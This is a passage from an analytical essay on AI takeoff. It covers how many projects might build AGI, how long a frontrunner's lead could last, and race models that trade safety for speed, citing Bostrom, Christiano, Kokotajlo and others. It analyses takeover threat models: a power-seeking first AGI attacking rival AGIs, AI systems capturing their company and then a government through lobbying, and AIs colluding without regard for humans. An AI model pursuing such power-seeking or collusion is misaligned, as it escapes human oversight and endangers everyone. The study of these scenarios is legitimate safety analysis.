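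Hanson thought this reflected how young the field was. New technologies tend to start in many forms and then converge on a standard design. Developers then compete on smaller variations and can use one another's improvements, while those who keep to unusual designs fall behind. Academic researchers had little reason to make their systems compatible, but companies with customers would have more reason to do so.

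On this point Hanson's forecast looks better so far. Nearly all leading language models use some version of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, so a training method that works for one has a good chance of working for another. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, which avoids the apple problem because the answers are in ordinary language. Yudkowsky allowed for some of this. He expected general insights to transfer better than an AI's learned concepts, and thought that sufficiently sophisticated AIs could trade them. He added that many such AIs would have to exist before a hard takeoff, because otherwise one project might already have pulled far ahead.

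Hanson also pointed to history, in which innovators have displaced their competitors less with each major transition. A few thousand individuals at most gave rise to all humans now living, so those with the first human-like brains almost entirely replaced their competitors. When farming spread through Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers supplied only about 20 to 50 percent of the later population, because the locals learned to farm quickly enough to survive. The Industrial Revolution was even less one-sided. Western Europeans were about 18 percent of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of people today descend from them. He explained the trend partly by the growing ease of sharing information, which lets an idea spread without its first owners replacing everyone else.

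The trend rests on only three cases. Counting descendants also misses much of what people fear. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe gained more in wealth than in population, and he allowed that a leading nation might come to dominate the world as much as Britain once did. Britain's rivals had decades to copy its factories. Copying protects rivals only if it takes less time than the frontrunner's next improvement, so the length of the lead matters too.

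A project may spread its own gains by selling its AI. Hanson discussed this for brain emulations, which he expected to arrive before hand-coded AI. He thought that once an emulation cost much less than a skilled worker's wages, some project would sell emulations despite the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible. The leading AI companies now sell access to powerful models, which a rival's engineers can use to write code. But a project doesn't have to sell its best model, and it could keep much of its advantage through secrecy.

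### Why someone may build a slightly worse version first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself. If many people are trying, and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will probably build it first. Several projects should therefore have AI that is mediocre at improving AI before any project has AI that is excellent at it.

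Suppose the best possible AI researcher would make research eight times as fast. If one project builds it before anyone has a useful weaker system, that project suddenly works eight times as fast as its rivals. But if projects first build systems that double the pace of research and then systems that quadruple it, with rivals one step behind, the rivals are working at four times the original pace when the frontrunner reaches eight. The frontrunner is then twice as fast as they are, and its last step only doubled its own speed.

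This argument depends heavily on the number of projects. An obvious improvement can wait for years when few people work on a problem and nobody expects to make much money from it, but somebody is likely to make it once many well-funded companies are looking. Christiano uses the same reasoning to explain why humans became so much more capable than chimpanzees. Evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build a civilisation, so large gains in that ability could go unrealised until they arose by chance, whereas AI companies are deliberately looking for such gains.

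Yudkowsky thinks this view greatly overstates how efficient the world is. He expects the path to AGI to involve what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, important facts that people could discover but hardly anyone knows. A project that found one might gain a decisive lead. Christiano accepts that secrets exist, but he expects important technology to take a lot of work and more people to join that work as the potential reward grows.

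His argument can also fail if a slightly worse version of a technology is much less useful. An aeroplane that can fly only nine-tenths of the way across the Atlantic can't be used to cross it, so the first plane that could fly the whole distance was much faster than the fastest ships, regardless of how many people had been building planes. If AI research has a similar threshold, perhaps because people have to do the last few tasks until AI can do all of them, rivals just below it could be much slower than a project just above it.

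Recent experience supports Christiano's order of events. AI was speeding up research, with people still involved, before any project had automated the whole job, and several projects have AI systems that help in this way. This is good evidence that weaker versions of the loop come first, but it doesn't show how quickly a project would go from the second-best version to the best. In the invented example, the steps from two to eight could take ten years or ten weeks. Christiano's argument is a reason to think a sudden jump by one project is less likely, but it doesn't rule out rapid self-improvement by all of them.

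### What if the projects have to share the chips?

Rivals can slow a project down simply by using chips that it could have had. The following illustration assumes a fixed stock of chips, equal projects and no sharing of results. It also assumes that the speed of research varies with the square root of computing power, so that a project needs four times the chips to work twice as fast. With $n$ projects, each one's speed compared with that of a single project holding all the chips is

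$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Four projects would each run at half speed, and a hundred would each run at a tenth.

In the growth model, splitting the chips lowers the constant that sets the overall pace, but it doesn't affect whether extra AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of research. At half speed, the 41-month explosion from the earlier example would take 82 months. If a project with all the chips could go from AGI to superintelligence in three months, one with a quarter of them would take six, which is still a hard takeoff on LessWrong's scale.

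Sharing can reverse the effect. Suppose every project can use a fraction $s$ of what each rival finds, and no two projects find the same thing. Each then advances at

$$\frac{1+(n-1)s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

times the speed of the single project. With four projects, this is 0.5 if they share nothing, 1 if they share a third of their findings and 2 if they share everything. Splitting the chips can help because, under the square-root rule, one large project gets less out of each chip than four small ones do. But projects that keep their work secret are likely to repeat one another's discoveries, and rivals often do both.

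The square root may also overstate the speed of small projects. It fits a project whose human staff stays the same size while its chips for experiments increase. Once AI does the research, chips supply the researchers as well as the experiments, so doubling the chips might come close to doubling the speed. Four projects would then each run at about a quarter of the single project's speed, and even complete sharing would only let them match it.

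A new rival can increase the supply of chips over time, because it brings its own investors and its orders encourage manufacturers to build more factories. Over several years, it may add about as many chips as it uses. Factories take years to build, so it can't do this within a few months, and competition for chips would therefore slow projects most in a short takeoff. Competition could also push projects to work faster, which would offset some of the delay.

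### The chance that at least one project has a rapid loop

Even if rivals slow every project down, more projects mean more attempts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each project has a 5 percent chance of achieving a rapid loop. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ projects succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.05)^n$$

This gives a 23 percent chance for five projects and a 40 percent chance for ten. But if either all the projects succeed or none do, the chance stays at 5 percent however many there are.

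The truth could be in between. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI research allows rapid loops at all, and that if it does, each project has a 50 percent chance of achieving one. Each project's overall chance is still 5 percent, but the results for the group are quite different.

| How the projects' chances are linked | At least one of five | At least one of ten | Exactly one of five | Exactly one of ten |
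|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23% | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| Partly shared | 9.7% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| All or none | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Which row is closest depends on what makes a loop rapid. If the cause is a secret insight, as Yudkowsky expected, each project is searching more or less separately, and the top row is a reasonable guide. If the cause is the balance between extra labour and growing difficulty, the projects are much more likely to succeed or fail together, because that balance is mostly a fact about AI research. Two companies with similar chips, models and training methods should see new ideas become harder to find at a similar rate. Most current estimates of whether progress will run away are about this balance, so the lower rows seem more realistic than the top one. Adding projects would then do little to change the chance of at least one rapid loop, but would make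 it much more likely that several projects have one.

In the table, each project's chance also stays at 5 percent as others join, but sharing chips might reduce it. If four projects at half speed each had half the chance, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one rapid loop would be 9.6 percent, still well above one project's 5 percent. Competition would have to cut each project's chance to about a quarter of its original value to bring the total down to 5 percent. If instead either all the projects or none would produce a rapid loop, any cut to the individual chance would cut the total equally.

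### Can one project still end up alone?

In the top row of the table, where projects succeed independently and rarely, going from one project to ten raises the chance of exactly one rapid loop from 5 to 32 percent, so adding projects doesn't by itself prevent a single winner. The table gives this result because it doesn't include copying. The nine other projects might learn enough from the successful one to follow it, or might already have systems almost as good.

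Hanson expected that with more competitors, the best would beat the second best by less, though it would beat the average by more. Issawiki suggests that Christiano's case against a single winner is similar. The runners-up have AI that is almost as capable, so they can resist the leader fairly effectively, and they soon reach the point where the leader was, though the leader will have moved on by then. Kokotajlo argues that the gap could grow very quickly, because a project with more innovations can use them to find the next ones faster. Adding rivals restrains the frontrunner most if they start close behind, and ten weak projects may restrain it less than one strong one.

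The clearest effect of having more projects is therefore to make it less likely that only one has a rapid loop, as long as some rivals are close to the leader and can learn from it. The effect on the speed of each loop is smaller and depends on whether rivals take chips from each other or add to the total supply, and on how much they share. More projects probably raise the chance that at least one loop is rapid, but perhaps only slightly.

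Yudkowsky never thought that several winners would solve the main problem. Even if many AI projects kept pace with one another and traded every improvement, he expected people to be left out, because nobody could install those improvements in a human brain. The AIs might reach a compromise among themselves and take off together without caring about humanity. Hanson disagreed because he thought the AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace with one another, and would find it hard to get rid of people without threatening the institutions that also protected the AIs.

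## How long a lead would one project need?

One project might need a lead of anywhere from days to decades, depending on how fast AI is improving and how quickly rivals can defend themselves. In late 2026, the best public models from the top laboratories are about level, while the best Chinese and open-weight models are some months behind. A lead of some months matters little at the recent pace of progress, but it could be decisive if progress became much faster and the lead stayed the same length.

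### Comparing the lead with the takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the gap between the first project and the second. If the takeoff lasts a week and the gap is three months, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second begins. If the takeoff lasts decades, several projects probably go through it together. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

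To see how long such gaps usually are, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First to have it | Months until the other had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 |
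| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 |

All six gaps are longer than a takeoff of a few days and shorter than one of several decades. Three are under five months, and the other three are at least three years.

Rockets and bombs also need factories, so they may be a poor guide to AI. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison. One such invention, public-key cryptography, lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Academics published two of its main methods in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known the ideas since the early 1970s. The government cryptographers were ahead for years without the academics knowing.

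Bostrom thought that globalisation and better surveillance might shorten these gaps but probably wouldn't eliminate them. Some projects would still have better staff or better luck. A rival that has chosen the wrong approach may need months to switch, even if it can watch everything the frontrunner does.

He compares copying to a headwind, which slows the leading cyclist more than those sheltering behind. But a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter. Similarly, a project that is far behind may be unable to use the frontrunner's latest methods, because they depend on earlier ones that it never developed. Governments can also hold a frontrunner back by taxing it, breaking it up or taking it over, and a foreign state might destroy it.

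Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still finish far apart. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year. People contribute most of the improvement for the first nine months, until the *crossover*, Bostrom's term for the point when the AI starts contributing more than everyone else combined. Superintelligence follows three months later. If the second project is six months behind, the first has superintelligence in month 12, while the second reaches the crossover only in month 15. Bostrom thought this would give the first project a decisive strategic advantage, even though the two takeoffs overlapped for six months.

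### What a lead is worth

Let $L$ be the length of the lead and $d$ the time in which AI's capability doubles. If both projects follow the same path, the frontrunner is more capable than the second project by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

| Length of the lead | Capability doubles yearly | Doubles monthly | Doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.01 | 1.2 | 2 |
| One month | 1.06 | 2 | 20 |
| Three months | 1.2 | 8 | about 8,000 |

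A three-month lead is therefore barely noticeable in a slow takeoff and enormous in a very fast one.

If growth is accelerating, the same lead also becomes more valuable as the takeoff goes on. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, an AI's capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the AI is a thousand times as capable as it was then. If a second project follows the same curve six months later, the first project's AI is about 1.3 times as capable as the second's when the first project reaches the crossover, and about 260 times as capable when it has improved a thousandfold.

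In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. If productivity rises in step with capability, and everyone else is as capable as the second project, a three-month lead gives a team that advantage only if capability doubles about once a week. A team with $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive, which requires capability to double every two weeks.

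A reader objected that a project could dominate the world without outproducing it, for instance by stealing what others make or by aiming only to defeat their armies. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that governments are more likely to seize a rich company's assets than to let it rob them. He did allow that what counts as valuable could change suddenly. If AI research ability became by far the most important resource, a company that had 0.01 percent of the world's resources might then have 90 percent.

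Historical examples don't establish how large an advantage one project would need. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for about four years and didn't conquer the world. One of Grace's readers thought it might have succeeded if it had attacked Soviet cities at once. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. But in the sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. Disease and many local allies helped them, though Kokotajlo argued that an AI could find human allies too.

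### More projects mean shorter leads

Suppose that each of $n$ equally strong projects will build AGI at a random time within the next five years, and that none affects the others. The expected gap between the first and the second is

$$\frac{5}{n+1} \text{ years}$$

The $n$ dates divide the five years into $n+1$ stretches with the same average length. The chance that the gap is longer than $g$ years is $(1-g/5)^n$.

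| Projects | Average gap | Chance of a gap over three months | Chance of a gap over one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 months | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 10 months | 77% | 98% |
| 20 | 3 months | 36% | 93% |

If a takeoff lasts three months, having twenty projects instead of two makes it much more likely that at least two will overlap. If it lasts a week, the first project would finish before the second started in more than nine cases out of ten, even with twenty projects. This is why Bostrom thought it so unlikely that two projects would go through a fast takeoff together.

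Real projects share suppliers and published research, so they're likely to finish closer together than random dates would suggest. If all five projects finished within the same year, the average gap would be two months rather than ten. A large gap is more likely if most of the projects are weak. For example, if only two of twenty companies can afford the necessary chips, the eighteen small ones don't shorten the gap between those two.

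### Could a soft takeoff still have a single winner?

A long takeoff gives rivals time to start, but Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could still win. He accepted Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860, because iron-hulled steamships could sink them. Using the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90 percent of the time, he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910.

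No country ever got thirty years ahead, so the great powers kept one another in check. But if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years of progress would take only 0.3 to 3 years, and Kokotajlo thought leads of that length were fairly common in technology. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that such a takeoff would let one AI project gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The historical premise is hard to test, and Kokotajlo admitted that he was not a historian. Sinking an old fleet is also easier than governing the countries it belonged to. Even if the premise is right, the lead may be too short. He described a frontrunner whose lead narrows from a year to six months. At 10 to 100 times the old pace, six months would bring 5 to 50 years of progress. It would reach thirty years, the lower end of his range, only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as before.

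A few months after publishing the post, Kokotajlo noticed a more serious problem, which was that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. He explained the mistake in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage).

Suppose every project gains 10 ideas a year and the frontrunner is 30 ideas ahead. The second project needs three years to reach the frontrunner's current position. By Kokotajlo's standard, a decisive lead is thirty years of progress at the old pace, or 300 ideas. If everyone then speeds up tenfold, to 100 ideas a year, a three-year lead becomes decisive because it amounts to 300 ideas. But the frontrunner is still only 30 ideas ahead, and the second project can now gain 30 ideas in less than four months.

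Whether a lead shrinks in this way depends on where the projects get their ideas. If each project relies only on its own discoveries, the lead stays the same length in time. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. In the example, the frontrunner would speed up three years before its rival and end up about 300 ideas ahead.

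If instead 90 percent of the frontrunner's 100 new ideas a year come from public research, the second project gains the same 90 and finds, say, 5 of its own. After a year, the frontrunner's lead has grown from 30 ideas to 35, but in time it amounts to only about four and a half months. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

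A reader told Kokotajlo that his main claim survived because a single winner was still possible. Kokotajlo agreed, but thought the argument for that claim had turned into nearly its opposite. The more projects a takeoff is spread across, the more strongly shared progress works against a single winner.

He still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. In the example, suppose the frontrunner finds 30 of its 100 yearly ideas itself, while its rival also gets the other 70 and finds 10 of its own. The lead then grows by 20 ideas a year and takes more than thirteen years to go from 30 ideas to 300. If progress speeds up a hundredfold rather than tenfold, this takes about sixteen months. A 30 percent share could therefore be enough, but only with a very large speedup or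 if each idea helped the frontrunner find the next ones faster.

### Nations, companies and coalitions

In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes, Christiano agrees that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen sooner if progress accelerated. But he doubts that something as small as a company could do the same. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* makes the case about nations more forcefully, arguing that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that China is still in the race.

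Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was imagining a company that took over the US government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism rather than war, probably after its own AI systems had taken over the company.

A country has to be ahead of the best project in any rival country, but a company trying to capture its own government has to be ahead of the other companies in the same country, which may be much closer behind.

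Rivals could also form a coalition and refuse to share their discoveries with the frontrunner. In the example with 90 public ideas a year, suppose a coalition kept all 90 for itself. The frontrunner would gain only its own 10 ideas a year, while each member gained at least 95. A lead of 30 ideas would be gone in about four months.

Kokotajlo expected such coalitions to be harder to organise than trade embargoes, because AI research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would be a single project, so one project would still have won. That is true by definition, but an alliance of ten governments is very different from a company, and it could win without any one member having been ahead at the start.

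### Can the first AGI attack before the second can defend itself?

A project might not need to be far more capable than its rivals if it could disable them early enough. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, who think several superintelligences would probably be safer for people than one, modeled this race. They assume that the first AGI seeks power and that a successful attack permanently disempowers an undefended rival.

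The model compares three lengths of time:

- $A$ is how long the first AGI takes to plan and carry out an attack.
- $D$ is how long the second AGI takes to plan and put in place a defence.
- $L$ is the lag between the two AGIs.

The outcome is unipolar, meaning that only one AGI remains in power, if

$$A < L + D$$

If an attack takes 10 days, a defence takes 5 and the second AGI arrives 90 days after the first, the second would be safe on day 95, 85 days too late. With a lag of 3 days, it would be safe on day 8, two days before the attack.

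Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "takeoff" in an unusual sense, to mean the period from when an AGI comes into existence to when it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence, perhaps before it is superintelligent. If this takes time $T$ for both AGIs, the attack comes at $T + A$ and the defence at $L + T + D$. $T$ cancels out when the two times are compared, so in this model a long takeoff does not protect the second AGI.

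To show how the model works, they suppose that somebody is confident that the lag will be months, while attacks and defences will take days. That person might assign these probabilities:

| From longest to shortest | Probability | Unipolar? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
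| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the lag and the defence can together take longer than the attack even if each alone is shorter. For example, an attack that takes 10 days still succeeds against a lag of 6 days and a defence time of 5, which total 11 days.

The figure of 0.92 depends entirely on the assumed lengths of time. In another example, the average lag is 15, the average attack time 30 and the average defence time 3. If these are in days, the probability of a unipolar outcome is only about 0.003.

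Their reason for expecting quick attacks comes from computer security. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have time to find one at random. The defender then has only a 1 percent chance of fixing the flaw that the attacker found. If the defender has time to find 99 flaws, the chance of blocking the attack rises to 99 percent. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides have few resources, but defenders may have it when both have many.

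#### Does takeoff time really cancel out?

It cancels only if both AGIs take equally long. If the first takes $T_1$ and the second $T_2$, the condition becomes

$$A < L + (T_2 - T_1) + D$$

Suppose the lag is three months and the second AGI's takeoff takes 20 percent less time, perhaps because its developers learned from the first. In a ten-day takeoff, it gains only two days. In a five-year takeoff, it gains a year and overtakes the first. If its takeoff instead takes 20 percent longer, it falls another year behind in the five-year case. The length of the takeoff therefore matters, because the same percentage difference in speed changes the gap more in a longer takeoff and can change the order. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that their model can allow for different takeoff times, but doing so means estimating more quantities.

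The model also leaves out how capable the two AGIs are when they fight. In the model, an attack on a rival with no defence always succeeds, whether the attacker is slightly ahead or vastly superior. Bostrom's six-month example relies on the distinction between a small and a vast lead in capability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter again if the chance of victory depended on relative capability, as it does in most models of conflict.

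With a 90-day lag and a 10-day attack, a defence has to be ready 80 days before the second AGI finishes its takeoff. People could prepare one earlier without that AGI, using weaker AI to find and fix software flaws automatically. If they succeeded, even a long lead might not let the frontrunner disable its rivals.

#### Would the first AGI choose to attack?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider an AGI that attacks only if it expects to gain by it. Suppose the AGI values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks only if it thinks its chance of success is above 50 percent. If a failed attack is instead worth 49, almost as much as leaving the rival alone, a chance of about 2 percent is enough. Severe penalties for a failed attack would therefore make an AGI want a longer lead before attacking.

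More rivals make a complete victory harder, because the frontrunner has to defeat all of them. Suppose ten rivals are 90 days behind, each with a defence time of 5 days, and the frontrunner can disable one every 10 days. It disables nine by day 90, but the tenth has its defence ready on day 95, before the frontrunner can disable it on day 100. The frontrunner might avoid this by attacking several at once, though splitting its resources could slow each attack. An AGI that isn't sure it is first also has more reason to defend itself and less reason to attack.

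Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the AGIs don't bargain. They think the second AGI would have little reason to make concessions, since the first could accept them and attack later. But if the two had a lot to gain from trade, the first might keep an agreement, which would make the outcome multipolar even with a long lag.

### How long are the leads in late 2026?

Leads among the top projects are very short. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reported the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it on the Epoch Capabilities Index within about a week. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists the two models at the top of the index.

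Their predecessors were also close. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a point is worth about 26 days and the gap is less than two months. But Fable 5.1 is 3 points ahead on software engineering alone, so the project with the higher overall score may not lead in the skills that matter most for improving AI. In Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), which covers a different test, GPT-6.2 Astra also comes first overall but does badly at software engineering.

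The gaps to open-weight and Chinese models are longer. Epoch AI gives these estimates, the first three of them from its list of findings on *Open-weight models* and the last from its comparison of the US and China:

| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed models in cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
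| Chinese behind US models, average since 2023 | 7 months (from 4 to 14) |

A lead measured in months depends heavily on the pace of progress used to calculate it. Epoch AI found that the four-month gap in early 2026 equaled 8 points on the index. At the usual 14 points a year, 8 points take almost seven months. Both figures could be right if the frontier had just moved unusually fast.

The choice of test matters too. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions aren't publicly available, but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests. When the Chinese company MoonshotAI released its open-weight Kimi-K3 in July 2026, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that MoonshotAI published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, as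 scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Percentages can make a gap look smaller than it is. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7 percent gap from Stanford's AI Index. That is a lead of more than six months if the underlying score rises 5 percent a year, but only about one month if it rises 30 percent a year.

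All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and the laboratories' unreleased models may be further apart. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November a research system built on an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum-computing conjecture from 2008. Anthropic also holds some abilities back until it considers them safe to release. It introduced Claude Fable 5 as a version of its more powerful Mythos class made safe for general use, and it later temporarily suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If one laboratory tests a model for four months before releasing it and another for one month, the first is three months ahead when their public models are tied.

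How much today's gaps might matter in a takeoff depends on whether a lead stays the same length in time or the same size in ideas, a distinction Kokotajlo draws. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a project four months ahead has about 2.2 times as much effective compute as its rival. If progress became ten times as fast and the lead stayed four months long, the ratio would be about 2,000. If the lead stayed the same size in ideas, it would shrink to twelve days and the ratio would still be 2.2. A one-week lead, like the one between the top two public models in November, would give a ratio of only about 1.6 at the faster pace, even if it didn't shrink. For one of those laboratories to pull far ahead of the other, progress would have to become much faster still, or its real lead would have to be much longer than its public one.

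## Do more competitors mean faster and less careful work?

More competitors probably mean faster and less careful work. A project that hurries gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner, but its rivals and everyone else share the extra danger. Several economists and philosophers have modelled such races, and most find that adding competitors makes the race riskier. The size of the effect depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Merging projects would reduce the pressure to hurry, but it would also pool their computer chips and concentrate power.

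### Trading care for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the first to finish takes everything. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

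A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its *enmity* towards other teams. At $e = 0$ it doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. But the team already had a $1/n$ chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

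$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With $\mu = 1$ and full enmity, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the safety level each team chooses from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. A team in a crowded race probably won't win, so it has less to lose from a danger it creates only if it wins. A higher $\mu$ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more and skipping precautions helps a team less.

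### When teams know how they compare

The next table applies the model's formulas to three cases, again with $\mu = 1$. The percentages are the chance of disaster.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
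| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity between teams always reduces risk, and risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability. They found the second result surprising. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team takes only as much care as it can without letting the second team pass it. Its safety level is the capability gap between the two teams divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, the top two are usually closer together, so the leader can't be as careful.

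Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take most of the risks, and when skill matters a great deal, a weak team is unlikely to win a crowded race. With half enmity and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

AI companies test their own models and one another's released ones, so they can no longer realistically be completely ignorant of capabilities. The teams in the model also choose their safety levels once and can't respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, and finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival reacts.

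### Can fear of disaster slow a race?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms compete to develop AI while society's ability to handle it safely improves at a steady rate. If the best AI gets ahead of that ability, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is moderate, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When it is high, restraint is stable but racing by both firms is not, and the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

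Two selfish firms can therefore hold back without being forced to, but only if they see the danger. In the model, both firms know how large it is. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, more of that total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each firm expects reaching AGI to do the firm itself more harm than good.

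Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race. Suppose AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which every firm would lose 20. If AGI is safe, the winner gains 10 and the others gain nothing. Winning is worth $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 20 = -5$ on average, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect $-10$ on average.

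An experiment gives some evidence about how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants, who repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they increased a player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

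The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no significant difference. In a later analysis of 338 participants, the clearest pattern was that people tended to play unsafe after their opponent had. Those who were behind also took more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. The researchers had not originally hypothesized either pattern, so both need testing again. The risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone.

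### How much faster could racing make a takeoff?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the speed and danger of takeoff, which it measures from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI, two of the AI Futures Project's milestones. In its model, each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

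Going slower reduces the danger because it gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI becomes very capable. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But delay also means spending longer with AI that is already risky, so a laboratory has to weigh the two effects.

Gan works out how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard (the monthly risks added together) before a racing laboratory will accept it. With $N$ laboratories, the minimum is

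$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

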